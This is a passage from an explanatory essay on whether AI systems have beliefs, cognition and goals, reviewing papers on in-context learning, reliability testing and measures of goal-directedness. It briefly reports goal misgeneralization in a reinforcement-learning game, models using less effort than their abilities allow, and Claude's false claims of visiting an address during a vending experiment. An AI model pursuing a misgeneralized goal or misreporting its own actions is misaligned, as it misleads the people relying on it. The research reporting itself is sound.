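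Chalmers replies that people are unreliable too. If a model consistently gives the same answer, right or wrong, that suggests it has a belief, true or false. When its answer depends on how the question is worded, it may have no definite belief on the subject. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls the human equivalent "in-between believing". Chalmers thinks current models are consistent enough on many subjects to have a large number of quasi-beliefs.

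A harder case arises when a user tells a model to play a villain, which can reverse many of its apparent beliefs and desires at once. Chalmers attaches quasi-beliefs to individual conversations, so they can differ between conversations without contradiction, but that doesn't help much if they reverse halfway through one. It is also easy to find a belief that fits a model's past answers, so a better test is whether the belief predicts what the model will do next.

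### Machines, roleplayers or minimal agents

In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) distinguishes three views on whether language models have mental states and whether it is appropriate for users to talk as if they do. On the "mindless machines" view, the answer to both questions is no. On the "mere roleplay" view, models have no mental states, but it is useful to talk as if they do, as we do with characters in a novel. On the "minimal cognitive agents" view, which Shevlin finds promising, models may really have beliefs and desires of a limited kind, and perhaps few other mental states.

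Like Grzankowski and colleagues, Shevlin rejects the argument that a model can't have beliefs because it only predicts words. But he thinks some mental concepts depend on a particular mechanism. People with aphantasia, who report having little or no mental imagery, can still work out how an object would look rotated. We say that they do this without imagery, not that they have a different kind of imagery. Belief seems to depend less on mechanism. If a friend avoids meat and campaigns against animal farming, we say she believes that eating meat is wrong without knowing anything about her brain. A machine is therefore a better candidate for beliefs than for states that depend more on mechanism, such as nausea.

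The roleplay view is good at explaining some of the strange things models say. In 2025, Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business in the company's offices. The model claimed to have visited an address in person and said it would wear a blue blazer and a red tie to deliver goods. Interpretivists needn't attribute those beliefs to it either, since anyone who did would have wrongly predicted that it would turn up in a blazer.

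When an actor plays an angry character, the actor's own intentions explain the performance. Shevlin asks what explains a model's performance if it has no intentions, and cites a manuscript by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman on the same problem. Perhaps the model just combines pieces of human writing, much as players of the Surrealist game "exquisite corpse" produce a picture together although each sees only part of it. Shevlin thinks this fits early models, which drifted between personalities, better than current assistants, which keep a consistent character while they use tools and take in new information. That consistency needs an explanation, though the explanation might not involve beliefs. Dung and Thormann (2026) add that researchers use "roleplay" in several possibly contradictory ways, so it isn't always clear what the roleplay view claims.

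Critics of the minimal-agents view can object that it implies chess programs have beliefs too. Shevlin answers that a chess program's "beliefs" are only about the game, while a language model's cover almost every subject and can combine to produce new ideas. He admits that models will fail some stricter definitions of belief, including one on which evidence against a belief must make the believer feel bad. But he thinks these definitions may be specific to human belief, rather than describing belief in general. Similarly, light-sensitive cells in insects and vertebrates have opposite electrical responses to light, but biologists still say that both kinds of animal can see.

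Shevlin therefore suggests treating belief as varying along several dimensions, such as how well it responds to evidence, how freely it combines with other beliefs and how much emotion it involves. Human beliefs vary in these ways. Someone with Capgras delusion may be convinced that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but never ask who did it or why. The travel agent's belief about the early flight might respond to evidence better than this delusion does, if the agent reconsiders the flight as soon as it sees a new timetable. But the belief probably involves no emotion, and it will disappear when the conversation ends unless the agent has a lasting memory.

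## Placing artificial systems on the scale

To apply the graded definition to an artificial system, we have to identify what it senses, how it processes that information and what it does as a result. The table does this for six systems, including the early chatbot ELIZA and a robot vacuum cleaner.

| System | Sensing | Processing | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Measures the temperature of a room | Compares it with a setting | Switches the boiler on or off |
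| ELIZA | Receives a typed sentence | Finds a keyword and applies a ready-made rule for rearranging the sentence | Prints a reply, often a question |
| Chess engine | Receives the opponent's moves | Searches possible continuations and scores the positions they lead to | Outputs a move |
| Language model answering one prompt | Receives text in small pieces called tokens | Calculates how likely each possible next token is | Outputs text, one token at a time |
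| Language-model agent with lasting memory | Receives requests, search results and its own notes from earlier tasks | Runs the language model many times, adding new results to the text | Uses tools, for example to buy a ticket, and saves new notes |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Detects walls, furniture and the turning of its wheels | Estimates where it is on a map and picks a route | Moves around and cleans the floor |

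Solé and colleagues attribute some cognition to all six, but a few qualify only on a generous reading of the definition. The thermostat warms a room, whereas ELIZA and the language model only produce text, which changes little until somebody reads it. If acting requires a direct effect on the world, the thermostat meets the definition more easily than the language model does.

The table also doesn't show how much cognition each system has. ELIZA and the language model both receive and output text, so they differ only in how they process it. Solé and colleagues place systems by judgement, and their placements of ELIZA conflict. In their main text, they group it with the Roomba vacuum cleaner as a system of low cognitive complexity, but in the caption to their diagram they put it at a moderate level, alongside IBM's question-answering system Watson. A test of how systems process information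 would make such placements less arbitrary.

### Fixed rules and changing rules

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) propose sorting systems into three classes by how a system's past affects the way it handles new information.

Class I systems have no memory. The response R at time t is:

R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t)

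Here I is the input, ε is random noise and α is the gain, or how strongly the system responds. The gain can change over time, but never because of the input. Anyone who knows the gain can calculate the input from the output, with some error from the noise. Kagan and colleagues give simple reflexes, ordinary resistors and on/off thermostats as examples.

Class II systems have an internal state that carries traces of earlier inputs, but their rules stay the same:

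R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t)

T is a fixed transformation, which may change the input so much that nobody could recover it from the output. The main example is a memristor, an electronic component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received before. Kagan and colleagues suggest blindsight may be another. People with this condition have damage to the visual cortex and can respond to things they aren't aware of seeing, apparently because other brain pathways process the signals in a fixed way.

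In Class III systems, the rules themselves change with experience:

Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ

Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ)

G is the rule that determines the next transformation from the current one and the system's latest response. Kagan and colleagues include networks of living neurons, recurrent neural networks (artificial networks that feed their activity back into themselves) and a memristor that adjusts its sensitivity in response to its recent activity.

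Simulations of a thermostat, a plain memristor and an adaptive memristor showed how an experimenter could tell the classes apart. When output was plotted against a repeating input signal, the thermostat's points fell on two fixed lines, one for on and one for off. The plain memristor traced a loop because the same voltage produced different currents depending on earlier input. It retraced that loop in every cycle, whereas the adaptive memristor's loop drifted. The delay between a change in the input's sign and the matching change in the output was zero for the thermostat and constant for the plain memristor, but grew steadily for the adaptive one.

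A further test for changing rules is less reliable. Kagan and colleagues sped up the input from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second and estimated the gain in each four-second stretch. The gain levelled off in the plain memristor and rose in the adaptive one, which they interpret as a sign of changing rules. But gain can also vary with input speed in a system whose rules are fixed. For example, a low-pass filter, which they place in Class II, weakens fast signals, so its gain would fall during this test.

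The thermostat is also an awkward example. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats as memoryless but "bang-bang" thermostats as having internal state, although "bang-bang" just means switching fully on or off. A timer controls when their simulated thermostat switches, regardless of its input. Many real thermostats turn the heating on at, say, 19 degrees and off at 21. At 20 degrees the heating could be on or off, depending on which limit the room reached last, so the thermostat has a very small memory.

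Kagan and colleagues say that having rules that change with experience is necessary for agency but not sufficient. The adaptive memristor has such rules, but it only adjusts its sensitivity and baseline using running averages, and hardly anyone would call it an agent. The claim that changing rules are necessary is more controversial. A chess engine usually keeps the same rules throughout a game, yet an interpretivist could say that it wants to win if attributing that desire to it predicts its moves. Kagan and colleagues would object that behaviour can mislead us about the mechanism behind it, but an interpretivist doesn't think the mechanism matters.

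In this hierarchy, the chess engine belongs with systems that have memory and fixed rules, because it typically stores positions it has already examined. So does ELIZA, which saves some of the user's remarks to bring up later but never changes its script. A robot vacuum cleaner that only records a map belongs there too. If the vacuum also adjusts its steering as its wheels wear down, its rules seem to change with experience.

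But this depends on how we describe the robot. Suppose it multiplies every steering command by a correction factor and updates the factor after each turn. The rules change if we count the factor as part of them, but if we count it as part of the robot's internal state, a single larger, fixed rule covers both the steering and the updating. We could redescribe the adaptive memristor in the same way.

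In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) accepted that whether a system counts as an agent depends on how it is described. They thought an agent must be able to change the rules that govern its state, as judged at a given "level of abstraction", meaning a chosen set of features used to describe the system. Kagan and colleagues reject the idea that agency depends on an observer's frame of reference, because agency would then not be an objective feature of a system. They therefore need a principled way to separate a system's state from its rules, and their examples don't supply one.

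### Learning with fixed weights

The difficulty is most serious for language models. Given the prompt "Paris 5, Rome 4, Lisbon 6, Amsterdam", a model may answer "9", having picked up that each number is a count of letters. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model's weights do not change, and a new conversation without the examples starts with no trace of the pattern.

Kagan and colleagues' examples support classifying a language model either as a system with fixed rules or as one whose rules change with its responses. They say the plain memristor has fixed rules because its parameters don't change. A language model's weights don't change during a conversation either, so it seems natural to treat them as fixed rules and the text as internal state. But each token the model outputs becomes part of the text and affects how the model handles what comes next, which resembles a system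 with changing rules. Kagan and colleagues also say recurrent networks have changing rules, even though a trained recurrent network usually runs with fixed weights too.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show how close the two descriptions are. A language model is a stack of blocks. In each block, a step called attention brings in information from earlier in the text, and a small network with fixed weights then transforms the result. Dherin and colleagues proved that if we remove the earlier text and change the small network's weights in the right way, the output stays exactly the same. For a simplified block, the smallest change that works is:

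ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

W is the small network's first set of weights, a is the output of attention without the earlier text, and δ is the change that the earlier text makes to a. These are normally large grids and lists of numbers, but the idea also works with single numbers. Suppose W is 3, and attention gives 2 without the earlier text and 4 with it. With the earlier text, the network computes 3 × 4 = 12. Here δ is 2, so ΔW is (3 × 2) × 2 / 2² = 3. The new weight is 3 + 3 = 6, which gives the same result without the earlier text, since 6 × 2 = 12.

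A model with fixed weights that has read some examples therefore gives the same output as a model that has not read them but whose weights have been changed. But the computer never calculates this change, which is only mathematically equivalent to what it does calculate. The required change also differs from token to token, whereas ordinary training produces one set of weights that is used for every later question.

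The equivalence also does not prove that a model is learning, because it holds even for an untrained network with random weights. Dherin and colleagues have stronger evidence from a simplified model with specially chosen weights, where the implied change matches one step of gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to other positions in the text but leaves models trained on language for later work.

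Lasting memory strengthens the case that the system's rules change. If the travel agent saves a note that its user refuses to fly before eight in the morning, it may reject early flights for months afterwards. Its experience has changed how it handles requests, even though its language model's weights are the same. But someone who counts the note as internal state can still say that the agent's rules are fixed.

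### What two schemes for AI measure

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring what a system can do, whatever the mechanism. A model that works out the letter-counting pattern has shown some ability to learn. The paper adds that a robust system should retain what it learns, and evaluators could check this by asking again in a later conversation.

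A framework from Google DeepMind divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, generating outputs such as text or movement, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and inhibition. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several basic faculties.

Burnell and colleagues propose to measure cognitive faculties in three stages. Evaluators first test a system on a wide range of tasks for each faculty, ideally with private questions that it can't have seen in training. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty. The resulting profile might show that a system reasons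 better than 95 per cent of the sample but learns better than only 30 per cent.

A cognitive profile shows which abilities a system has and how they compare with people's, which a general scale of cognition doesn't show. But Burnell and colleagues present only hypothetical profiles, and they say that good tests are still lacking in areas such as attention, learning and metacognition. Comparison with people also works badly for simple machines. A thermostat and a robot vacuum cleaner would both come last on most faculties, although only the vacuum cleaner can find its way around a flat.

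It can also be hard to keep a test focused on one faculty. Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to test whole systems, including their built-in tools, because that is what people use. But if a system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory. They recommend at least giving the human participants the same tools.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, are more interested in what agents might do to the world. They rate agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy is how far an agent can act without outside direction, and they adapt its levels from a scale for self-driving cars. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. Goal complexity ranges from pursuing one goal directly to balancing many subgoals and, at the top, generating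 new goals. Generality is the range of tasks that an agent can do. They rated four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Efficacy, or how much a system can affect its environment, is the clearest example of what a general scale misses. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare an AI financial adviser that recommends trades with one that can make trades worth millions of dollars. Both could process the same information, but the second can do far more damage. AlphaGo has a low efficacy rating because it affects only a game of Go, however well it plays.

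A thermostat, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't rate, would score 3 for efficacy by their criteria because it has a small effect on the physical world without human help. That is higher than the score for ChatGPT-3.5, whose replies affect the world only through the people who read them. This comparison might be useful for assessing risk, but it would be a strange way to rank the two by cognition.

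### Weights and cut-offs

In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores at least as high as ChatGPT-3.5 on every dimension, so it ranks higher overall however we weight the dimensions. Waymo's car scores higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality, so their order depends on the weights.

Two invented systems show how much the weights can matter. Atlas is a program that runs on thousands of processors, and Burr is a small robot that finds its own charger and replaces its own worn parts. Suppose Atlas scores 9 out of 10 for computation and 1 out of 10 for agency, meaning self-maintenance, while Burr scores 3 for computation and 6 for agency.

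If both dimensions count equally, Atlas averages 5 and Burr averages 4.5. If agency counts twice as much as computation, Burr averages 5 and Atlas only about 3.7. Atlas scores higher only if computation has more than 5/11 (about 45 per cent) of the total weight. A computer scientist and a biologist could therefore agree on every score and still disagree about which system has more cognition.

Agreeing on the weights wouldn't necessarily settle which system ranks higher overall, because Solé and colleagues' cognition spaces show only relative positions. Suppose we raise Burr's agency score from 6 to 8. Burr was already above Atlas on that axis, so their order stays the same and the map fits either score. But with equal weights, the change raises Burr's average to 5.5 and puts it ahead of Atlas.

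*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) recommends profiling models instead of ranking them, because one model may be more accurate than another but worse at judging when it is likely to be wrong.

Even so, a profile or score alone does not determine whether a system is cognitive. With the original scores and equal weights, a cut-off of 4 would classify both Atlas and Burr as cognitive, a cut-off of 4.8 would include only Atlas, and a cut-off of 6 would exclude both. The scale provides no basis for choosing among these cut-offs.

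People often need cut-offs for things that come in degrees, such as drunkenness. Legislators set a limit for drivers by considering how alcohol affects driving, and some countries set a lower limit for new drivers or bus drivers. The purpose of the limit determines what the police measure and how much alcohol is allowed.

A company deciding whether an AI agent may spend money without approval has a practical reason to set a cut-off. It could require the agent to read prices correctly at least 999 times in 1,000, regardless of its computing power. A cut-off is much harder to justify when the question is simply whether the agent is cognitive. The scale may have a natural break, as it would if Buckner is right that cognitive processes share an underlying mechanism. If it doesn't, we have to choose where to draw the line.

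### Getting it right once or every time

Even for a single capacity, it isn't obvious whether to judge a system by its best or its usual performance. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, show how much the choice can matter. They tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with four variations on one task.

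Each model answered every question six times. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues estimated how often it would be right on a single try. They also imagined sixteen tries at each family, four for every question, and estimated how often the model would be right at least once and how often it would be right every time. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in sixteen | Right all sixteen times |
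|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 100 | 92.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 100 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 99.3 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 98.8 | 18.6 |

One success is too low a standard for concluding that a model can do a task. By that standard, all four models can do nearly everything on the test. But someone who answered a yes-or-no question sixteen times by tossing a coin would have only a 1 in 65,536 chance of being wrong every time.

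The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, but they got all sixteen right for an average of 85.8 per cent of families. If errors were spread evenly and at random, a model with a 97 per cent chance of success on each try would get all sixteen right about 61 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61). The errors must therefore be concentrated on particular questions.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that the models usually have the capability but fail to use it consistently, which their results only partly support. When one of the twelve best models failed in a family of four variations, it usually failed on just one and answered the other three correctly every time. But across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from variations that a model got wrong on all six tries. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variation.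 A model that always fails on one variation may lack something that variation requires.

The effect of extra reasoning also suggests two kinds of failure. When Gemini 4 Carbon spent more effort on each question, the share of mathematical and rule-following families it got completely right rose from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent. It evidently had the ability and needed more steps to use it reliably. On questions about images, the same change raised its score only from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent, which looks more like a limit on what it can perceive. Errors in visual perception made up 73 per cent of all the models' wrong answers.

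Some failures have little to do with ability. A safety filter blocked Claude Opus 5.5 from answering on 1.6 per cent of its tries. Counting these and its few other unanswered tries as correct would raise its score for getting all sixteen right from 63.0 to 67.4 per cent. Kelly and colleagues count them as failures, which makes sense for someone who needs an answer but not for someone who wants to know whether the model can count mugs.

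It would also be unfair to demand perfection from machines if people don't achieve it. Individual people answered the original question in each family correctly 90.8 per cent of the time, but Kelly and colleagues didn't test them on the variations or repeat any questions. If people's errors were random, someone that accurate would get all sixteen right only about 21 per cent of the time. Their errors probably aren't random, but people who can count mugs still miscount occasionally.

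The results probably understate how reliable the models are on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues used only questions that at least one AI model had already got wrong. They also didn't test agents, which may have to get many steps right in a row.

How reliable a system needs to be depends on what happens when it fails. A mathematician who can check every proof a model produces may be happy with one success in sixteen. If the travel agent reads timetables correctly 97 per cent of the time, most people would say it can read a timetable, but they might still want to check the departure time before it buys a non-refundable ticket.

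## Does the system have goals?

Two robots deliver letters in an office. Every morning both take Anna's post to her desk by the same route, steering around people. One robot follows a stored route and drops the letters at the end of it. The other recognises Anna's desk and heads for it. Both sense, process and act on information, and someone watching them would have no reason to place one above the other on a scale of cognition. Then Anna's desk is moved to the far end of the corridor. The robot that recognises the desk takes the letters to its new position, while the robot with the stored route leaves them where the desk used to be.

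One robot was pursuing an outcome and the other was following a routine, but they behaved the same way until the environment changed. No amount of watching them on ordinary mornings would have shown which was which.

### Changing the environment

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions affected the world in a different way. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water as well as a valve would, but it wouldn't adjust to a wider pipe. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

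The test is fair only if the firm finds out. If someone covered the camera of the robot that recognises Anna's desk, the robot would miss the new desk too, though its goal would not have changed.

A thermostat fails the test. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, imagines connecting one to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the temperature drops, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, so the room gets colder still. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat isn't an agent by itself, but that a thermostat together with its designers is, because the designers would have built it differently for a cooler. They say the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning, because training in a different world would have produced a different program, but the finished program no longer adapts.

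A language model's weights are also fixed after training, but the model can respond to new information. If the travel agent reads a notice that the "confirm" button on an airline's website now cancels bookings, it may stop pressing the button. Under this definition, that would be evidence that it is an agent.

Researchers have seen a trained program behave like the robot with the stored route. Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character avoids enemies and collects a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the program generally ignored it and ran to the end. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position during training helped.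 A program trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to collect it wherever it was placed.

Moving the coin showed that the original program wasn't pursuing coins, but not whether it was trying to reach the end of the level or just had a habit of running right. To tell these apart, the researchers would have to make another change, such as putting the end of the level on the left.

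### How much better than chance

Kenton and colleagues' definition sorts systems into agents and non-agents. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree, and quantifies Dennett's intentional stance. The paper's measure is how much better than chance we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it is trying to do well on a given utility function, which is a rule that assigns a value to each outcome.

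Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a short corridor. The cheese is equally likely to be at the left or right end, and the mouse can tell where it is. The utility function gives +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

The calculation doesn't assume that the mouse is perfect. It considers every level of success that a cheese-seeking mouse could have, and for each level it uses the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so as to assume as little as possible. In this example, the predicted probability of turning towards the cheese is:

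P(towards) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

β stands for how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. At β = 0 the mouse turns at random, and as β grows it becomes nearly certain to turn toward the cheese. We choose the β that best predicts the mouse's actual choices, take the average log probability of those choices under that β, and subtract their average log probability under a coin toss.

Suppose the mouse turns towards the cheese 90 per cent of the time. The best β is about 1.1, which predicts exactly 90 per cent, and the score is:

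- **Assuming it wants cheese:** 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 ≈ −0.33
- **Assuming a coin toss:** ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69
- **Difference:** about 0.37

The unit is the nat, which measures information using natural logarithms. A mouse that turned towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time would score 0.19, and one that always did would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

These numbers are easier to understand as evidence. If the mouse turns towards the cheese nine times and away once, that record is about 40 times as likely for a mouse that has a 90 per cent chance of turning towards it each time as for one that turns at random.

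The measure can distinguish a goal from a routine only if the environment varies. A mouse that always turns right will find the cheese half the time and score 0 if the cheese's position varies, but will score 0.69 if the cheese is always on the right. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes behaviour in the conditions tested, and that different conditions can change the score.

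A mouse that reliably runs away from the cheese scores as high on this measure as one that reliably finds it, because the same utility function with its sign reversed predicts its behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving such a mouse a negative score if this seems wrong. The maximum score rises with the number of options. It is 0.69 for the mouse's choice and about 3.4 for a chess position with 30 legal moves, so comparing raw scores for a mouse and a chess program would tell us little.

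The measure also depends on which outcomes we consider. If we count a system's own actions as the outcome, any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets a perfect score, since we can always say that it wanted to do what it did. So MacDermott and colleagues think it wouldn't be very informative to score a language model on the text it writes. For the travel agent, a better outcome to consider would be whether it obtains tickets, because it can write fluently about tickets without obtaining one.

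When we don't know a system's goal, we can search for the utility function that best predicts its behavior, but the result may be surprising. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a small grid where a program had to reach a goal area without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the area from one square to as many as four, the score for the goal of reaching it fell, although the program still played optimally, because accidental success had become more likely. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the program always went to the nearest squares, so the goal of reaching those particular squares predicted its path better than the goal of reaching any square in the area. Yet a program whose goal was to reach any square in the area would also take the shortest path.

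Means and ends are also hard to separate. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system's choices affect an outcome only through an earlier step, the system will seem at least as directed towards the step as towards the outcome. If buying a ticket is the only way the travel agent can affect whether its user reaches Lisbon, its score for buying the ticket will be at least as high as its score for getting the user there.

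### Trying and being able

A mouse with a poor sense of smell may want cheese badly and still turn the wrong way. MacDermott and colleagues' measure would give it a low score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare what a system achieves with what its abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

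Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 centimetres, and the model would reach 18 if it made full use of its skill at measuring. If it reaches 17, its goal-directedness is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model less skilled at measuring, which could reach at most 17, would score 1 for reaching that height.

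In the spring of 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in Blocksworld, a simulation with three to five blocks. Each measurement of a block had a small random error, and the models were told they could measure as often as they liked. To find out how well a model could measure, the researchers had it estimate the height of a single block as its only task. They then simulated building 10,000 towers with errors of the same size, always choosing the blocks that seemed tallest.

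Most of the models did less than their abilities allowed. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but started building instead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

To test whether longer conversations made the models less accurate, the researchers had the Gemini models do each step separately within one long conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the undivided task, which suggests that length wasn't the main problem. Encouragement helped somewhat. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when its instructions included "really go for it" and worse ones when it was told its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what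 it could do.

The models also ranked in roughly the same order on four building tasks, one of which included random errors in the model's actions and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. When the researchers kept knocking down a tower and recorded how persistently each model rebuilt it, the order was again similar, with some exceptions among the Gemini models. This consistency makes it more plausible that the scores reflect something lasting about each model.

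But the measure relies on models using their full ability on the small tasks. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks demand less goal-directedness than long ones. If a model were careless about measuring even a single block, the measure would underestimate its ability and so miss its carelessness on the larger task.

A low score also doesn't show that a model lacks goals. Everitt and colleagues measured only how far the models pursued the goal in the prompt, and they note that developers may have trained the models to keep their output short. A model that measures each block once could be pursuing brevity effectively. A high score doesn't rule out that a system is following a fixed routine. A machine that always measured each block twenty times and stacked the two tallest would score 1, and so would the robot with the stored route on any morning before Anna moved.

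### A language model in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a model's behaviour and also searched inside it for goal-related information. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, move through grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, some open and some walled like a maze. The model received the whole grid as text, with one symbol per square, and chose one step at a time. They instructed it to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible.

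The researchers compared the model's moves with those of an optimal policy, which always takes a shortest path. All of the model's moves were optimal in open grids, but only 66.6 per cent were in the most maze-like grids. Performance also fell as the grids grew, from 97.3 per cent at the smallest size to 78.7 per cent at the largest.

Arghal and colleagues then rotated the grids, reflected them, and swapped the start and goal squares. These changes leave the task just as hard, and they made no significant difference to the results. A model that had only learned to head for a certain corner would have done worse, so GPT-OSS-20B passed the test that the robot with the stored route failed.

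The model also reached the goal in every run when it first had to fetch a key to open a locked door. The researchers then removed the door but left the useless key. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the goal slightly less often than in matching grids without a key (71.4 against 75.5 per cent), but with about a hundred pairs of runs, that difference could be chance.

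Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The instructions may also have contributed, because they explained at some length how keys open doors and stressed that the agent must pick up the key first. Removing that passage from the instructions for grids without doors would show how much of the attraction to keys came from training. Either way, a single score for reaching the goal square would not show that something else also affected where the model went.

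The researchers looked for a map inside the model by training probes to identify what was in each square from activations recorded just before the model began its written reasoning. On 11 by 11 grids, a small neural network used as a probe got 75.7 per cent of the squares right, while a simple linear probe got 39.1 per cent. The resulting maps placed the goal less than two squares from its true position on average, but they often marked neighbouring squares as the goal too and missed many walls. As with the first probes of Othello-GPT, the more complex probe may have computed part of the map itself instead of reading it from the activations.

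A move that is wrong on the real grid could be sensible on the model's own map. On average, 57.9 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been optimal on the map the probe recovered. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate map of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal. This is plausible, but with only four possible directions, some wrong moves would fit an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, about 87 per cent of the model's moves fitted the real grid and 82.5 per cent fitted the recovered map, so the probe probably introduced some of the map's errors.

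Another probe tried to predict the model's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time using activations from before the model reasoned and 66.5 per cent using those from afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The earlier activations were more useful for predicting longer sequences. From these, the probe got all of the first five moves right in 7.3 per cent of runs, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Random guessing is easy to beat here, since a path through a grid often continues in the same direction for several steps. The results are consistent with the model first representing a rough route and then focusing on its next move.

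Arghal and colleagues also replaced some of the model's activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. Replacing them in a single layer did not change the model's move in any of 456 attempts. Replacing them in all layers always changed it, but that comes close to showing the model another grid. The evidence that the model used the map is therefore weaker than the evidence that its behaviour followed the goal.

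### Choosing a frame of reference

All these tests depend on the researchers' choices of a system, a set of outcomes and a range of environments. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that no measurement of agency can avoid such choices. Starting from Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency, it says that an observer has to decide where the system ends and its environment begins, what counts as a cause of its actions, what makes a goal meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. The paper calls this set of decisions a reference frame.

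The office robots show why the first decision matters. Suppose a technician updates the stored route whenever someone changes desks. The robot alone still follows a routine, but the robot and technician together find Anna as reliably as the other robot does.

Deciding whether a system has goals is harder. Abel and colleagues point out that we can describe anything as pursuing a goal. We can say that a broken thermostat stuck on one setting has the goal of giving that setting, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone it is a rock. Mathematically, every possible behaviour is optimal for a goal that values all outcomes equally.

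MacDermott and colleagues' measure handles two of these cases. A goal that values all outcomes equally scores 0 because it predicts no better than chance. Any goal we attribute to the rock also scores 0, because the rock can do only one thing. The broken thermostat is still a problem, because it gets a perfect score if we treat its setting as the outcome. We can prevent this by excluding a system's own outputs from the possible outcomes, but that is one of the decisions that Abel and colleagues describe.

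Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but that doesn't follow from the need for a frame. Someone walking forward through a train might be moving at 5 kilometres an hour relative to the train and 105 relative to the ground. Both speeds are facts, although neither makes sense without a frame. Physicists can calculate one speed from the other, but nobody has a similar rule for agency. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, and mention predictive power as one possible principle.

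### An empty maze and a choice of cheeses

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their examples is a mouse that may be looking for cheese in a maze that contains none. Every path is equally good for finding cheese, so random wandering looks the same as searching. They think this makes MacDermott and colleagues' definition too permissive, since any behaviour is optimal for a goal the mouse can't affect.

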